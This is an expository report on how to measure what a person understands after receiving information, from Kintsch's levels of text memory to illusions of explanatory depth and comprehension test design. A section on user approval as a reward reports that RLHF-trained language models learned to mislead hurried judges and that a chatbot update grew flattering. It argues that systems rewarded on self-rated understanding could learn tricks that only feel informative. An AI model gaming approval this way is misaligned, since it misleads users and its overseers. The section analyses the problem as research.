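# Measuring How Well a Person Understands a Topic After Receiving Information

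## What does it mean to have understood something?

Measuring understanding means finding out what a person has grasped about a topic after receiving information on it. Teachers do this with exams, and psychologists who study reading do it with questions about short texts. A doctor should do it before a patient consents to surgery. The same need now arises when people ask AI systems to explain things such as tax rules or blood tests. In this report, the *reader* is the person who receives the information, whether by text, speech, video or conversation, and the *communicator* is the person or AI system that gives it.

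The example throughout is a 600-word explanation of how a heat pump warms a house in winter. In summary, a liquid with a very low boiling point, the refrigerant, flows through a coil outside the house. The refrigerant is colder than the outdoor air, even when the air is −5 °C, so heat passes from the air into the refrigerant and boils it into a gas. An electric compressor squeezes the gas, which makes it hot. The hot gas runs through a coil indoors, gives up its heat to the rooms and turns back into liquid. A valve then lowers the pressure, which cools the refrigerant again, and the cycle restarts. Since most of the heat comes from outdoors and the electricity only has to move it, one unit of electrical energy can deliver about three units of heat to the house.

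A reader who nods after finishing an explanation of heat pumps may remember its wording. They may hold new true beliefs, for instance that heat pumps work in frost. They may understand how the facts fit together, seeing the cold refrigerant, the compressor and the warm room as parts of one mechanism. Or they may just feel that they have understood. Any of these can occur without the others, and a test of one can easily be mistaken for a test of another.

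### Remembering a text and picturing what it describes

The psychologist Walter Kintsch, working with Teun van Dijk, distinguished three levels at which a reader can retain a text. The surface level is the exact wording. The *textbase* is the meaning the text expresses, however it is worded. The *situation model* is the reader's mental picture of what the text describes, which they must build by combining the text with what they already know. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson give the example of a turtle sitting on a log while a fish swims under the log. Readers immediately conclude from their mental picture that the turtle is above the fish, although the text doesn't state this.

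Their longer example is a school text about the heart, with a passage on the valves that let blood pass from the upper chambers to the lower ones. A reader who never connects this passage with the layout of the chambers may still recite it, and may even report correctly that it was about valves, but could not make correct inferences about how the heart works. Similarly, someone may recite that a heat pump's refrigerant evaporates outdoors and condenses indoors without understanding why that heats a house.

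Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, analysed an experiment by Susan Zimny that separated these levels using only yes-or-no answers. Zimny wrote 18 texts of 150 to 200 words about familiar routines, such as a trip to the movies. After reading, people judged whether each test sentence had appeared in the text. Some had appeared word for word. Others were light paraphrases, inferences that any reader would draw, new sentences that suited the story, or new sentences unrelated to it. One group took the test immediately, and others took it after 40 minutes, two days or four days.

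People grew readier to say yes as time passed, so raw percentages would have misled. Kintsch and colleagues therefore converted them into *d′* ("d-prime"), a statistic for how well people tell one kind of sentence from another, here with the unrelated sentences as the baseline. They then subtracted:

- strength of the wording = *d′*(original sentences) − *d′*(paraphrases)
- strength of the textbase = *d′*(paraphrases) − *d′*(inferences)
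- strength of the situation model = *d′*(inferences) − *d′*(new sentences that suited the story)

The comparison works because a paraphrase differs from the original only in wording, while an inference shares only the situation. Memory for the wording appeared only on the immediate test. Memory for the textbase started strong and faded, though some remained after four days. Memory for the situation model stayed high throughout, as shown by people mistakenly "recognising" sentences they had never read because those sentences fit their understanding of the situation.

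This result does not establish that situation models always outlast wording. Kintsch and colleagues warn that forgetting depends on the material and the task, and that other studies have found both lasting memory for wording and forgetting of situations. Zimny's readers were also already familiar with going to the movies. Most people don't know a refrigerant cycle that well, so the situation model they form of one may fade faster.

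The experiment does establish that memory of a text and a model of its subject are separate things, which a tester can measure separately. Different things may also improve each one. Kintsch argued in a 1994 review that what helps people remember a text does not necessarily help them learn from it. In notes on *Kintsch, W. (1994). Text comprehension, memory, and learning*, Matuschak connects this thesis to the value of having many routes back to the same idea.

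### What a person who understands can do

Philosophers have also approached understanding through what it enables a person to do. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Petri Ylikoski (2009) follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability, not a sensation or mental episode. It consists of knowing what depends on what, which lets a person correctly infer what would happen if something were different. People can demonstrate it by controlling a thing, predicting its behaviour or explaining it, each to varying degrees. Other things being equal, a technician who can repair more faults understands the heat pump better, as does a householder who can predict its behaviour over a wider range of weather. None of the three is enough as the sole criterion. Nobody can control past events, for example, and some people predict well without being able to put their knowledge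 into words.

Alison Hills has drawn up a more exact list for one kind of understanding, understanding *why* something is so. Her six abilities, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives them, are easier to take in with a case. Let the fact be that the outdoor coil takes in heat at −5 °C, and the reason that the refrigerant inside is colder than that. A reader who understands why can:

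- follow someone else's explanation of it;
- explain it in their own words;
- work out, from the coldness of the refrigerant, that the coil takes in heat;
- work out, if the refrigerant were at +2 °C instead, that the coil would lose heat to the air;
- supply the right reason on learning only that the coil takes in heat;
- supply the right reason on learning only that the coil is losing heat.

On the plainest reading of Hills, a person must have all of these abilities to understand why something is so, although the abilities come in degrees and some cases may require others as well. The list explains what is missing when a reader accepts the word "because" on trust. That reader can repeat that the coil takes in heat because the refrigerant is cold, but can't work out what happens when the temperatures change.

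Philosophers dispute how special these abilities are. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, reports considerable agreement that explaining, drawing conclusions and answering questions are part of understanding why, but argues that ordinary knowledge requires the same sort of ability and that these abilities are unlike practical know-how. Kareem Khalifa calls them "especially unspecial", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). Christoph Kelp objects that an all-knowing being might understand everything while sitting passively and inferring nothing. This dispute makes little difference to measurement, because both sides expect a person who understands to be able to answer a tester's questions, and the tester can ask even a passive being to draw inferences.

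The disagreement with Kintsch looks more serious, because it is about whether understanding is an internal model or an ability to perform. Ylikoski grants that an internal model is plausibly one of the causes of understanding, but points out that we judge whether the model is correct by what the person can do, never the other way round. Kintsch's own method supports this point, since Kintsch and colleagues inferred the strength of the situation model in Zimny's experiment from participants' answers and did not observe it directly.

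### True beliefs and the sense of having got it

A reader can know what a text claims and not believe it. Someone may correctly report that a heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, but privately dismiss the claim as salesmanship. And if the text is wrong, a careful reader may come away with a coherent but false picture of how the machine works. So a tester has to decide whether to mark answers against the text or against the facts, and has to use the facts if the aim is to find out whether a communicator has informed people.

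Philosophers disagree about how much truth understanding requires. Someone who thinks an arsonist burned down their house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down. But if understanding required every belief to be true, an expert who was wrong about one minor detail would not understand their subject. Catherine Elgin goes further and allows even central beliefs to be false. Her example, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a second grader who thinks that humans descended from apes. This is strictly false, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but the child has grasped something about evolution. Other philosophers resist that conclusion, but people ordinarily speak of understanding in degrees, which supports Elgin at least in part. A reader who pictures heat as a fluid that a heat pump moves indoors is wrong about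 what heat is, but will still predict the pump's behaviour correctly in most conditions. An exam made up only of true-or-false statements about heat will underrate this reader.

Feeling that one understands something is different from understanding it. The philosopher Carl Hempel worried that a poor explanation can completely satisfy the person who asked for it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives conspiracy theorists as an example. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The feeling is still useful, and Ylikoski describes it as a signal that one knows enough to stop searching. A reader who gets this feeling too early will stop too soon. People often think they can explain how a device works in more detail than they can, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

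### Six ways to test the same reader

Researchers have developed a handful of tasks based on these ideas, each with its own literature. Here is an example of each for the heat pump text.

| Task | Sample | What the response mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "From 1 to 7, how well do you understand how a heat pump works?" | The feeling of having understood |
| Factual question | "Which part raises the pressure of the refrigerant?" | Memory of the text, or earlier knowledge |
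| Inference question | "What would happen if the refrigerant in the outdoor coil were warmer than the air?" | The situation model |
| Probability | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that a heat pump can draw heat from air at −5 °C?" | A belief and its strength |
| Written explanation | "Tell a neighbour, in your own words, how cold air can help to warm a room." | The ability to assemble the mechanism unaided |
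| Transfer problem | "Why does a refrigerator warm the kitchen?" | Use of the mechanism where nobody taught it |

The answer to the last question is that a refrigerator is the same kind of machine as a heat pump, with the food compartment in place of the outdoor air. It draws heat out of the food and releases it into the kitchen through a coil, along with the heat from the electricity that runs the compressor. No sentence in the heat pump text contains this, so reciting the text does not help.

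Readers do all six tasks after they finish reading. Psychologists also take measurements during reading, such as the time a reader spends on each sentence. Kintsch and Rawson note that these measurements capture the process in more detail but can disrupt it, while later tests don't interfere with reading but are affected by forgetting. They recommend combining measures.

The *validity* of a test is the degree to which it measures what its makers claim it measures. Its *reliability* is the degree to which it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. The question about the compressor is probably very reliable, since a reader who knows the word today will know it tomorrow and any two markers will agree on the answer, but it has poor validity as a test of whether the reader grasps the mechanism. The written explanation is a much more valid test of that, but it is less reliable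 because two markers may give the same paragraph quite different scores. A test needs some reliability, because a score that varies purely by chance measures nothing, but even a perfectly reliable test can measure the wrong thing.

### What did the information add?

Even a valid and reliable test doesn't show where a person's understanding came from. Philosophers disagree about whether one person can pass understanding to another simply by telling them something. Myles Burnyeat thought not, at least not in the way that one passes on the time of a train. Hills's reason is that understanding is an ability, and abilities are hard to pass on. Stephen Grimm replies that if you ask why I am late and I answer "traffic", you understand straight away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this works provided that the listener already has the right concepts. That seems correct, so what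 a reader understands at the end always depends on both the information and what the reader brought to it.

If 200 people read the heat pump text and then average 14 out of 20 on a test, that score doesn't show whether the text taught them anything, because they might have scored 13 before reading it. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, the standard work on such problems, Campbell and Stanley (1966) examined 16 research designs against 12 threats to valid inference. (They apply "validity" to the conclusions of a whole study, a wider use than the one above.) The design with one group and a single test afterwards is the weakest. They call it the "one-shot case study" and class it as "pre-experimental". *Threats to validity of Research Design* criticizes it for "a total lack of control".

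The obvious fix is to add a *pre-test* before the reading, with the same questions as the *post-test* or equivalent ones. If the average score rises from 9 to 14 out of 20, people have gained 5 of the 11 points still available, a fraction called the normalised gain. But Campbell and Stanley class this design as pre-experimental too. People may do better the second time because they have seen the questions before, or because they looked up refrigerants between the tests.

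Hence the *comparison group*, which takes both tests and reads something else in between, perhaps 600 words on the history of fireplaces. If its average goes from 9 to 11, then 2 points of the rise needed no heat pump text at all:

gain from the text = (14 − 9) − (11 − 9) = 3 points

The experimenter should assign people to the groups at random, so that the keen engineers don't all choose the heat pump text. With random assignment and enough people, the experimenter can also compare post-test scores alone, which avoids using a pre-test that alerts readers to what they should look for in the text. The choice of comparison text matters as much as having one. Almost any explanation of heat pumps will look good compared with the history of fireplaces, but the same explanation may add nothing to the best existing one.

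An AI system can write the heat pump text in seconds and then answer the reader's follow-up questions. People usually assess such an answer by whether it is accurate and clear and whether they like it. What the reader can do afterwards is a separate matter, which the tasks above help to measure. To judge a system by what its readers come to understand, evaluators would need a valid measure and a fair comparison group. Training a system on that measure would be harder, because the measure would become the *reward*, the number that training pushes the system to increase. Training reinforces whatever raises that number, whether or not the reader understands more.

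## Can people simply be asked whether they understood?

Asking people how well they understood something takes a few seconds and costs almost nothing. The question "How well do you understand this, from 1 to 7?" works for a text about heat pumps and for one about blood tests, whereas someone who knows the topic has to write new comprehension questions for each. Many AI products already collect something similar by letting users give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

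A tester needs these ratings to rise and fall with understanding. It would not matter much if they were simply too high. If every reader overrated their understanding by exactly one point, the tester could subtract the point. Someone comparing two explanations of a heat pump could skip even that step, because the better explanation would still get the higher average.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

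Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), found that people rate their understanding of everyday mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes the training, in which participants saw illustrated examples of how people at levels 1, 4 and 7 would explain how a crossbow works.

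Participants next rated their understanding of 48 things, including a zipper and a can opener. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these and rated themselves again. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they also had to answer a diagnostic question that they could get right only if they understood the mechanism. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and gave another rating. For a heat pump, the diagnostic question might be why the machine needs a valve as well as a compressor. Someone who has written a fluent paragraph about "transferring heat" may be satisfied with it until they try to answer that question.

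People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain, and Rozenblit and Keil took the drop as a sign of the illusion of explanatory depth. Carelessness on the first rating doesn't fully account for the drop. In a passage quoted in Skeptophilia's blog post *the illusion of understanding* (2015), which discusses their paper, they report that warning people about the test made the drop smaller but did not remove it.

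They also ran versions of the task with other kinds of knowledge, such as national capitals, the plots of films and how to cook pasta. Ratings fell most for mechanisms, which suggests that people aren't equally overconfident about everything. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the drop as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories. One plausible reason is that people who can't name the capital of Mongolia find this out as soon as they try, but people can use a zipper every day without discovering that they don't know how it works.

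This pattern has held up only in part. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, reports six preregistered experiments, whose plans were on public record before the data were collected. The illusion appeared for familiar film plots and, as before, did not appear for common procedures. But when people rated a list that mixed procedures with the other items, the illusion did not appear for any of them. Because the effect depends on what else is on the list, it is a shaky basis for correcting anyone's self-rating.

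### What does the drop measure?

The usual interpretation is that people who try to explain how a zipper works discover gaps in their knowledge of zippers. If so, explaining a zipper should not change how well they think they understand helicopters. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people recruited online. Participants rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them and then re-rated all six.

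In the first two experiments the six things were all devices. The third used two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American. The second and third experiments also had a group that explained nothing. These people typed out a dull paragraph describing a bedroom, which took some effort but didn't require them to explain anything. The average ratings before and after were:

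| What people rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing they had explained | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.47 → 3.11 | 4.07 → 3.86 |
| The things they had not explained | 3.99 → 3.45 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 4.01 → 3.59 |
| All six, after copying a paragraph | no such group | 3.56 → 3.37 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

People rated their understanding of helicopters lower after trying to explain zippers, and their understanding of snow formation lower after trying to explain speedometers. The averages in the table suggest that ratings fell further for the things people had not tried to explain, but Meyers and colleagues caution against drawing that conclusion because the pattern varied from item to item.

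The copying group matters more for measurement. These people had learned nothing new about their own ignorance, and still their ratings fell. Subtracting their drop, in the same way that one subtracts a comparison group's gain on a test, leaves the part that explaining caused. For the explained device in the second experiment this is

(3.47 − 3.11) − (3.56 − 3.37) = 0.17 points

on a seven-point scale. The same sum gives 0.06 points in the third experiment. For the unexplained things it gives 0.25 and 0.27. So in the second experiment about half of the famous drop for the explained device happened without any explaining, and in the third experiment most of it did.

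Even these remainders are a little uncertain. More people finished the copying task than the explaining task (172 against 156, then 145 against 119), which suggests that some participants gave up when asked to explain something. Those who stayed may have been more inclined to question themselves. Meyers and colleagues point out, however, that the effects were smaller in the third experiment, where more people dropped out.

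A rating may fall even when nothing relevant has happened, because people often give higher answers the first time they are asked a subjective question than when they are asked again, a pattern psychologists call initial elevation. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz likewise argue that first ratings in these experiments are biased upward. On this account, the act of rating inflates the first number, and the second would have been less inflated with or without the zipper.

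Ratings may also drop because people reinterpret the scale. Someone who rates their understanding of zippers a 5, then learns that the experimenter wanted a causal chain from first step to last, may choose a 3 the second time without feeling any more ignorant. Meyers and colleagues left out the crossbow training in their first experiment. In their second, they told people from the start to consider whether they could state how each step causes the next. First ratings of the same six devices were about half a point lower than in the first experiment, although they came from different people, and explaining still lowered them further. Reinterpreting the scale therefore does not fully explain the drop.

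Wilson discusses another possible explanation, regression to the mean, in which extreme first ratings are partly due to chance and second ratings tend to be closer to the average. This can't explain much of the change in the group's average, because chance errors go in both directions. The second round should raise the low ratings about as much as it lowers the high ones, leaving the average roughly the same.

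Wilson also objects to the design that Meyers and colleagues used, because re-rating all six things on one page encourages people to compare them. But Wilson's own results are similar. Participants rated their understanding of 12 devices and explained six of them. Their ratings fell even more for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, the opposite of what Wilson had predicted. In a second experiment, some of the drop lasted a week, and participants also gave lower ratings for devices they had not seen before.

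As the Waterloo thesis proposes, explaining a topic seems to show people the gaps in their knowledge of it and also make them feel less knowledgeable in general for a while. The best evidence for the first effect comes from an analysis in which ChatGPT graded the explanations. People whose explanations fell furthest short of their first self-rating lowered that rating the most, but only for the topic they had explained. That part of the drop is evidence of what a person knows. The rest is more like a change of mood, so it doesn't help a tester measure understanding of a particular topic. For example, taking a hard quiz on tax rules first would probably also lower readers' ratings of how well they understood a text on heat pumps.

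### Which question are people answering?

People who say they understand a stapler may be thinking of how its spring works, or they may only mean that they can staple things together. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, suspected that when psychologists ask people how well they understand a device's mechanism, people often rate how well they can use the device. They asked 329 undergraduates how well they understood 41 devices, each shown in a photograph. Half of the students saw the devices whole, and the other half saw them opened up or in pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for devices with their parts visible, and ratings were higher for the whole version of 40 of the 41 devices.

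Changing the photograph moved ratings by more than a point, even though nobody explained anything. That is several times the effect of writing an explanation in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, although the comparison is rough because the participants and devices were different. Part of the change may have been reasonable, because a student who sees six unfamiliar pieces of metal learns something about how little they know about staplers.

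The second experiment removed that possibility by dropping the photographs. Before each rating, some of the 381 students judged whether a statement about an unrelated mechanism was true, for example that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Others judged a statement about what something is for, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. A third group judged no statements. Average ratings were slightly lower after statements about mechanisms (4.84) than after statements about purposes (5.10) or no statements (5.11). Zemla and Corral concede that the questions about mechanisms were harder and may simply have lowered people's confidence. Still, ratings were nearly the same after statements about purposes as after no statements, which fits the idea that people think about what a device is for unless prompted to consider how it works.

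Brief reflection also helps. The British Psychological Society describes experiments in which people became less confident after considering whether they could explain something, without actually explaining it. Five seconds of reflection lowered their confidence as much as 20 seconds did. If they had been silently composing an explanation, the longer pause should have had more effect. The researchers interpreted this to mean that people quickly judged how complicated the thing was. Reflection had less effect for simple objects.

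A tester who has to use a self-rating can improve it by asking "Could you explain, step by step, how cold air helps to heat a room?" instead of "Did you understand?" The specific question takes no more effort to ask.

Better wording doesn't protect a rating from everything else that affects it. Zemla and Corral review some of the other influences:

- People rated their understanding of findings in neuroscience higher when they saw pictures of brain activity than when a bar chart gave them the same information.
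- People thought that they understood a phenomenon better if they heard that scientists understood it.
- People who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane were more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

Access to information has a similar effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that this illusion will grow as access gets easier. When asked whether they understand a topic, people with an AI system open can easily answer whether they could look it up instead.

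### Do ratings follow test scores?

*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes overestimating what one has just learned as "rather the rule than the exception". As noted above, a constant overestimate would be harmless. For decades, researchers have used written texts to study whether people's ratings are at least in the right order. A person reads several texts, rates their understanding of each and takes a test on each. The researcher then checks whether the person scored higher on the texts they rated higher.

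A common statistic for this is the *gamma correlation*. Take every pair of texts that differ in both rating and score. Let C be the number of pairs in which the higher-rated text also has the higher score, and D the number in which it has the lower one. Then

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

A reader whose ratings always put the texts in the right order gets 1, and a reader who guesses gets 0 on average. Dunlosky and Lipko (2007), in *Metacomprehension*, give a typical value of about 0.27. That means that if a reader says they understood one text better than another, and the test scores differ, the reader is right about 64% of the time, when a coin would be right 50% of the time. (How well people judge single answers is a different question, with its own measures.)

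Even if each rating is a weak signal, an AI company with a million ratings could average away the noise, provided that the errors were random. Sometimes they aren't, and a study of university teaching shows the effect.

*Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same physics at Harvard. In one class, the instructor gave a polished lecture. In the other, students worked on the problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the solution. Every student had one class of each kind, on different topics, and half the students had them the opposite way round. After the class with group work, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test, but their feeling of having learned was 0.56 standard deviations lower.

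A smooth lecture is easy to follow, and students take that ease as a sign of learning. When they struggle with a problem, they feel they are failing to understand it. If the university had chosen its teaching method by asking students how much they had learned, it would have chosen the worse one. Asking more students would have made the university more confident in that choice without correcting it.

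Something similar may happen when people learn from AI. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four chatbots, all versions of the same language model. The baseline chatbot gave a single comprehensive answer, as ordinary chatbots do. The second asked users to explain its answer in their own words and then corrected them. The third presented counterarguments and likely misconceptions, and the fourth gave hints and held back the solution.

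Participants did two tasks. In one, they spent six to eight minutes asking about an academic concept until they felt they understood it. In the other, they had 10 to 15 minutes to work on a logic puzzle with coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded against a fixed marking scheme.

On the concept task, users of the baseline chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 and got an average grade of 1.90 out of 3. Users who had to explain the answer back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but got a higher average grade, 2.36. As a percentage of each scale's range, the baseline group's self-rating was about 91% and its grade was 63%, compared with 83% and 79% for the explain-back group. On the puzzle, the baseline group again had the lowest grade, 1.40 out of 4, and the group with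 hints did clearly better (p = 0.002, effect size 1.14 standard deviations).

The title overstates the results. Grades on the concept task did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = 0.156), and the difference between the baseline and explain-back groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.073). It's also hard to tell whether self-ratings differed between those two groups, because four of the six comparisons listed under "Understanding" in the table of questionnaire results repeat the statistics for the grades to the last digit, which looks like an error. The percentages above also treat self-ratings and grades as if they were on the same scale, but there is no guarantee that rating one's understanding 4 out of 5 corresponds to any particular grade.

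The comparison also has problems. The three special chatbots offered summaries and quizzes that the baseline lacked, and gave shorter answers. Participants took no test beforehand, so some groups may have known more to begin with. The explain-back group had also just practised what the open question asked for. Eleftheriou and colleagues acknowledge that they recruited partly through personal networks and measured only immediate results.

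The study does show fairly well how little the users' opinions revealed. Even the group that scored lowest rated its understanding close to the top of the scale. Scores for trust and user experience did not differ significantly between the four chatbots (p = 0.89 and p = 0.36), although the puzzle grades did. A company that looked only at its satisfaction survey would have concluded that all four were about equally good.

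AI adds a difficulty that textbooks don't, because a user can succeed at a task with the AI's help and take the result as evidence of their own understanding. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) therefore proposes distinguishing what people produce with AI, what they understand, how they assess themselves and how accurate that assessment is. It notes that the direct evidence is still narrow and comes mostly from law-school admission questions, mathematics tutoring and surveys of office workers.

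### User approval as a reward

An AI company could use thumbs-up ratings as its measure of understanding and train its system to get more of them. Most large chatbots have been trained in roughly this way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the system's answers, usually by choosing the better of two. A second model learns to predict these judgments, and its predictions become the reward used to train the system.

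Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a language model on human feedback affects people who have little time to judge its answers. Before and after the training, people had a few minutes to decide whether an answer to a question about a long passage, or to a programming problem, was correct. The training made people more likely to approve of answers, but it did not make the answers more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and by 18 for the programs. Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone, but more convincing answers got more reward, so the training reinforced whatever made them convincing.

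In a less well-known part of the study, the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers instead of for human approval. Correctness went up, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People who read the answers about the passages often chose "unsure", because the model had learned to pick the right answer but had no incentive to explain it well. On the programming problems, people became more confident and better calibrated. So rewarding correct answers avoids much of the damage, but it does not by itself produce explanations that a reader can follow.

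These experiments are two years old, their models were weak by current standards, and participants judged whether an answer was correct rather than their own understanding. But the problem has since appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Small trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version.

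Rewarding a system for making readers feel informed would have the same weakness as a reward that encourages flattery. The experiments above identified several things that raise self-rated understanding without teaching anybody anything: a picture of a brain, a mention that scientists have worked out the explanation, a smooth delivery, and a view of the machine with its cover on. A system trained on self-ratings could arrive at such methods without access to this research, because it would try many ways of answering and keep the ones that scored well. It would also learn to avoid asking readers to explain anything back, since doing so lowered ratings in the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth.

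User ratings of understanding are therefore a poor choice of reward. Better wording would help somewhat, as would asking readers for the rating after they have tried to explain the topic. But once they have tried, the tester can learn more by grading the explanation than by asking for a rating.

Self-ratings are still useful for finding out when people think they understand something before they do. An AI company could ask a small random sample of users two or three questions on the topic right after they rate an answer. If users who give a thumbs-up to explanations of tax rules can't then apply the rules, the company will learn that a thumbs-up on those explanations doesn't reliably show understanding.

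## What do comprehension questions show?

Comprehension questions are better evidence of understanding than self-ratings because someone other than the reader can check the answers, and a reader who only feels informed can get them wrong. But a reader who answers correctly may have already known the answer, worked it out from the wording of the question, or guessed.

### What different questions demand

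Testers usually distinguish literal questions, whose answers are in the text, from inference questions, whose answers the reader has to work out. Here is one of each for the heat pump text:

- *What does the valve do to the refrigerant?* (a) Raises its pressure. (b) Lowers its pressure. (c) Filters it. (d) Measures its temperature.
- *The valve sticks open and no longer lowers the pressure. What happens on a cold day?* (a) The house gets warmer, because the refrigerant stays hot. (b) The outdoor coil stops drawing heat from the air. (c) The refrigerant freezes in the outdoor coil. (d) Nothing, because the compressor does the heating.

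The answer to both is (b). The first question requires memory for one sentence. The second requires a situation model, because the reader has to combine the fact that the drop in pressure cools the refrigerant with the fact that heat enters it outdoors only because it is colder than the air. The wrong options are informative too. Someone who picks (d) probably thinks the machine makes its heat from electricity, while someone who picks (a) understands that the refrigerant stays hot but not that hot refrigerant can't take in heat from cold air.

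The tester could turn the second question into a true-or-false statement, which is quicker to write and answer, but a reader who understands nothing would then have a 50% chance of guessing correctly. An open question ("What would happen if the valve stuck open?") makes lucky answers rare, but somebody has to mark the replies.

Whether a question is literal depends on what the person has read. If the text had a sentence about stuck valves, the second question would only test memory. Every user has a different conversation with an AI chatbot, so the same question may require one user to make an inference and another to repeat what the chatbot just told them.

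Questions about even a single sentence can be shallow or demanding. Lee, Godwin and Drieghe (2024), in *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading*, describe an experiment by Weiss and colleagues with sentences such as "The chef that distracted the waiter sifted the flour onto the counter." People answered 97% of easy questions correctly ("Did a chef do something?") but only 83% of difficult ones ("Did the waiter distract the chef?"). They also reread more when the questions were difficult. So the choice of questions can affect how carefully people read, as well as what the tester finds out.

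In a *cloze* test, readers fill in words removed from a text. The test needs very little preparation, since a program can delete every seventh word, but how much understanding a blank requires depends on the missing word. Almost anyone can complete "heat passes from the outdoor air into the refrigerant, which boils the ____", but completing "the refrigerant is ____ than the outdoor air, so heat passes into it" requires knowing that heat flows from warmer things to colder ones.

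Another method is to ask whether a sentence has the same meaning as one in the text, which readers can no longer see. The psychologist James Royer developed a standard version, the sentence verification technique, which uses four kinds of sentence. For the sentence about the valve they might be:

- the original: "A valve then lowers the pressure, which cools the refrigerant again" (yes);
- a paraphrase: "The refrigerant gets cold again because a valve reduces its pressure" (yes);
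- a small change that alters the meaning: "A valve then raises the pressure, which cools the refrigerant again" (no);
- a new sentence on the same topic: "An engineer should check the valve for leaks every year" (no).

Readers who remember only the wording tend to accept the third sentence and reject the second, while readers who remember the meaning do the opposite. The method works for nearly any text and doesn't need an expert to come up with clever questions. However, it tests only whether people took in what the text says, not whether they can draw conclusions from it.

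Comprehension tests also differ in whether people may look back at the text, according to LD Online, a website on learning disabilities. If they are allowed to, a literal question mainly tests whether they can find the right sentence.

### Right answers without understanding

Anyone who speaks English can read "The florpent gribbles in the outer stell" and say where the florpent gribbles, although the sentence means nothing. In the same way, a reader who has no idea what a refrigerant is can answer many literal questions about heat pumps.

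The options in a multiple-choice question also give clues to the answer. Here is a badly written example: *How can a heat pump warm a house in frosty weather?* (a) It burns gas. (b) The refrigerant is colder than the outdoor air, so it can take in heat from it. (c) It always stores heat from the summer. (d) It can't. A person who has read nothing about heat pumps will choose (b) because it is the longest and most detailed option. The word "always" makes (c) look like an exaggeration, and (d) contradicts the question.

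Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, ran two experiments in which 197 college students answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, without seeing the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those who did better without the passages also tended to have higher verbal SAT scores, and questions that were harder in the normal test tended to be harder without the passages too.

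These correlations are more damaging to the test than the scores themselves, because they suggest that it ranked students similarly even without the passages. If students had only gained a few easy points from badly written options, the test could still have ranked them by how well they understood the passages. Katz and colleagues concluded that performance depends substantially on factors other than understanding the passages. Freedle and Kostin disputed this in 1994, using questions from the SAT and other entrance exams, and Katz's group defended its conclusion in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, a later study of the revised test, again found scores well above chance and classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

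The passages made some difference. For *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (1993), Powers and Wilson gave 350 high-school students questions from the revised SAT without the passages. According to Education Week (1994), these students did better than chance but worse than 10,000 others who had taken the test normally, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. The correlations that Katz and colleagues found are also partly to be expected from a test that does measure reading comprehension, since people who read well have usually learned more from reading and reason better about words.

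For a tester who wants to know what one text taught, however, it doesn't matter whether the extra points come from clues or from an excellent education, because the text did not supply them either way. The tester can give the questions to people who have not read the text, then drop or rewrite any that most of them get right. PAR, a test publisher, says it did something similar for the Gray Oral Reading Test, which many American psychologists use with children. It reports rewriting all the comprehension questions and making them open-ended so that the answers depend on the passages.

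### Guessing and "I do not know"

A reader who guesses blindly on a question with *k* options is right once in *k* attempts, so for every *k* − 1 wrong guesses there is, on average, one lucky right one. With R right answers and W wrong ones, the usual correction removes the expected number of lucky answers:

corrected score = R − W / (k − 1)

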